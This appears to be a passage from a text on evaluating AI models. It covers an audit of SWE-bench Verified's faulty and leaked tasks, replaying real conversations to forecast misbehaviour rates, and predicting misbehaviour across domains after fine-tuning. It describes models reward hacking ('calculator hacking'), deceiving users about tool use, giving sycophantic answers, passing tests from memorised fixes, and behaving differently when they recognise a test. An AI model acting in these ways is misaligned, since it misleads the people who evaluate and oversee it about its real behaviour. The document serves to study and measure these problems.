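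OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark and recommended that developers stop using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests passed only fixes written in a particular way. One task, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

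The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tasks are probably more common among those than in the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside information, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The 362 tasks outside the audit may also have faults, including tests that accept wrong solutions.

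OpenAI separately looked for leaked tasks by having GPT-5 question three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). GPT-5 had the correct fix for each task and up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of it. Other models then judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the change to a line of code that checks usernames. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks had leaked, so nobody can subtract the effect of leaks from a score.

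Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, but a model that remembers the original fix can also pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer fixing a real bug can't look up how the next version fixed it, so passing a test from memory doesn't predict success in use.

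Testers can repair a task with a faulty test by correcting the test, but they need to replace a leaked task, however good its tests are. If they kept old solutions, they can rescore them with the corrected test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI now recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix.

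### Replaying real conversations

Instead of writing questions, a developer can take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
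2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, and use it to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are available only for disallowed content.

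Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven for the challenging prompts. Like other tests built around one model's mistakes, the challenging prompts may not trigger a fault that only a newer model has. Replay could have revealed one such fault before release, the "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-5.1. This was a new form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended.

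Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table shows how often replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the true rate than two alternatives.

| Replay compared with | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from challenging prompts | Closer in 4 of 4 | Closer in 2 of 5 |
| Assuming the previous model's rate | Closer in 8 of 11 | Closer in 3 of 9 |

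Overall, replay did no better on the preregistered measure than assuming that nothing would change. It was most useful for the types of misbehaviour that did change, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be.

Replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on those of the previous model. The difference between the two replays shows the effect of changes in what users write. Any difference between the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations and the real rate comes from the artificial environment, where, for example, tools may behave differently from the real ones. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without this source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor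 of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Measuring rare misbehaviour also takes many replays. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 independent replies puts the rate below about three in 100,000. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within half its value takes about 1.5 million replies. These figures assume that the grader never misses a case. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so if it always missed one type of misbehaviour, both rates would exclude that type and the forecast would still look accurate.

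### Limits of replay

Privacy restricts which conversations a developer can use. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. If people behave differently in those settings, the forecasts don't apply there.

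Outside testers usually have no access to such data, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Its researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts were less accurate but still informative.

Users and their questions also change. If the transit agency introduces a new ticket in March, February's conversations will contain no questions about it. Testing on the most recent conversations reduces this problem, but a new feature or group of users can still make them unrepresentative.

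Replay also tests only one reply at a time. Suppose a passenger asks for the cheapest ticket, and the old model asks how old she is. The saved conversation then includes her age, and the new model gets credit for recommending the right ticket, even though it might never have asked her age in real use. Williams and colleagues simulated longer conversations in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

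An agent's accuracy on single steps can be a poor guide to its success on whole tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete only 67% of 20-step tasks if its errors are independent and it can't recover from them. Testing the whole task requires a copy of everything the agent might act on, such as files, websites and mailboxes, as it was when the task began. Developers can have another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. Williams and colleagues call this approach promising, but making the simulated tools realistic remains the main obstacle to better forecasts.

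### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use. This can happen even when the test questions cover the right topics in the right proportions.

Let r be the share of test items that the model recognises as a test, b₁ its rate of misbehaviour on those items and b₀ its rate on the others. The test measures r b₁ + (1 − r) b₀. If the model takes a share r′ of real conversations for tests, and b₀ and b₁ are the same in use, the true rate is higher than the measured one by

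(r − r′)(b₀ − b₁)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. If it classifies 40% of test items and 2% of real conversations as tests, the measured misbehaviour rate is 3.4% and the true rate is 4.9%. Adding more test items of the same kind won't close this gap.

A new model can also look safer than an old one just because it recognises more of the test items. If the next version recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, its measured rate falls to 1.8%, while its rate in use stays at 4.9%. Testers who compare versions should therefore report how often each one recognises the test.

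Williams and colleagues report that models judged that they were being tested far more often in traditional tests than in replayed conversations, where the rate was similar to that in real use. Real conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a written test, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. But testers can count only the cases they can observe, for instance in a model's written reasoning. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the measured rate may be too low.

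### Predicting behaviour in new domains

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. They know what is in this dataset, so "in-distribution" has a clear meaning again, at least for the fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may also start giving dangerous advice about home repairs.

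Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether a model's rate of bad behaviour in the training domain predicts its rate in other domains. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe or sycophantic answers (those that flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong) in one domain, such as medicine or law. They varied settings such as the amount of data and the length of training, then had another language model judge the fine-tuned models' answers in several domains.

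For each pair of domains, the rates of bad answers lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, as in "accuracy on the line". Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line per pair to all five models, and R² was at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs in their main analysis.

The harder test is to predict the rates of a model that wasn't used to fit the line. They left out each of the five models in turn, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the left-out model's rates in the new domain from its rates in the training domain. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as good as always predicting the left-out model's average rate in the new domain, and negative if they are worse than that.

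| Behaviour | Tests | Median R² | Tests with negative R² | Median typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 points |
| Sycophantic answers | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 points |

The typical errors are almost the same for both behaviours, even though R² is much higher for sycophancy. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so it can be very low when a model's rates barely change. In the worst case, for a model trained on bad advice about extreme sports and tested on cooking, R² was −6.81, but the typical error was 14.3 points, not far above the median.

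A developer could use such a line to decide what to test first. If the predicted rate of unsafe answers about home repairs is 40% for a new model, the developer has enough reason to stop and investigate, even if the prediction is off by ten points. If the predicted rate is 5%, the true rate could easily be too high to accept, and only a direct test on home repair questions would show whether it is.

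The prediction also depends on keeping the training method and the judge the same. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope of the line was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of the models and 0.37 when they trained only the last three, so a line fitted to one method could be badly wrong for another. The judge classed 25.4% of 547,156 answers as unsafe under its main instructions and 4.3% of the same answers under an alternative set, although the rates followed a line in both cases.

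A line exists only for pairs of domains where someone has already tested several models, so it can't predict behaviour in an untested domain. These models had also learned from deliberately bad examples, and some gave unsafe answers up to 98% of the time. The results therefore help little in forecasting behaviour as rare as calculator hacking, which occurred in 35 of every 100,000 replies.
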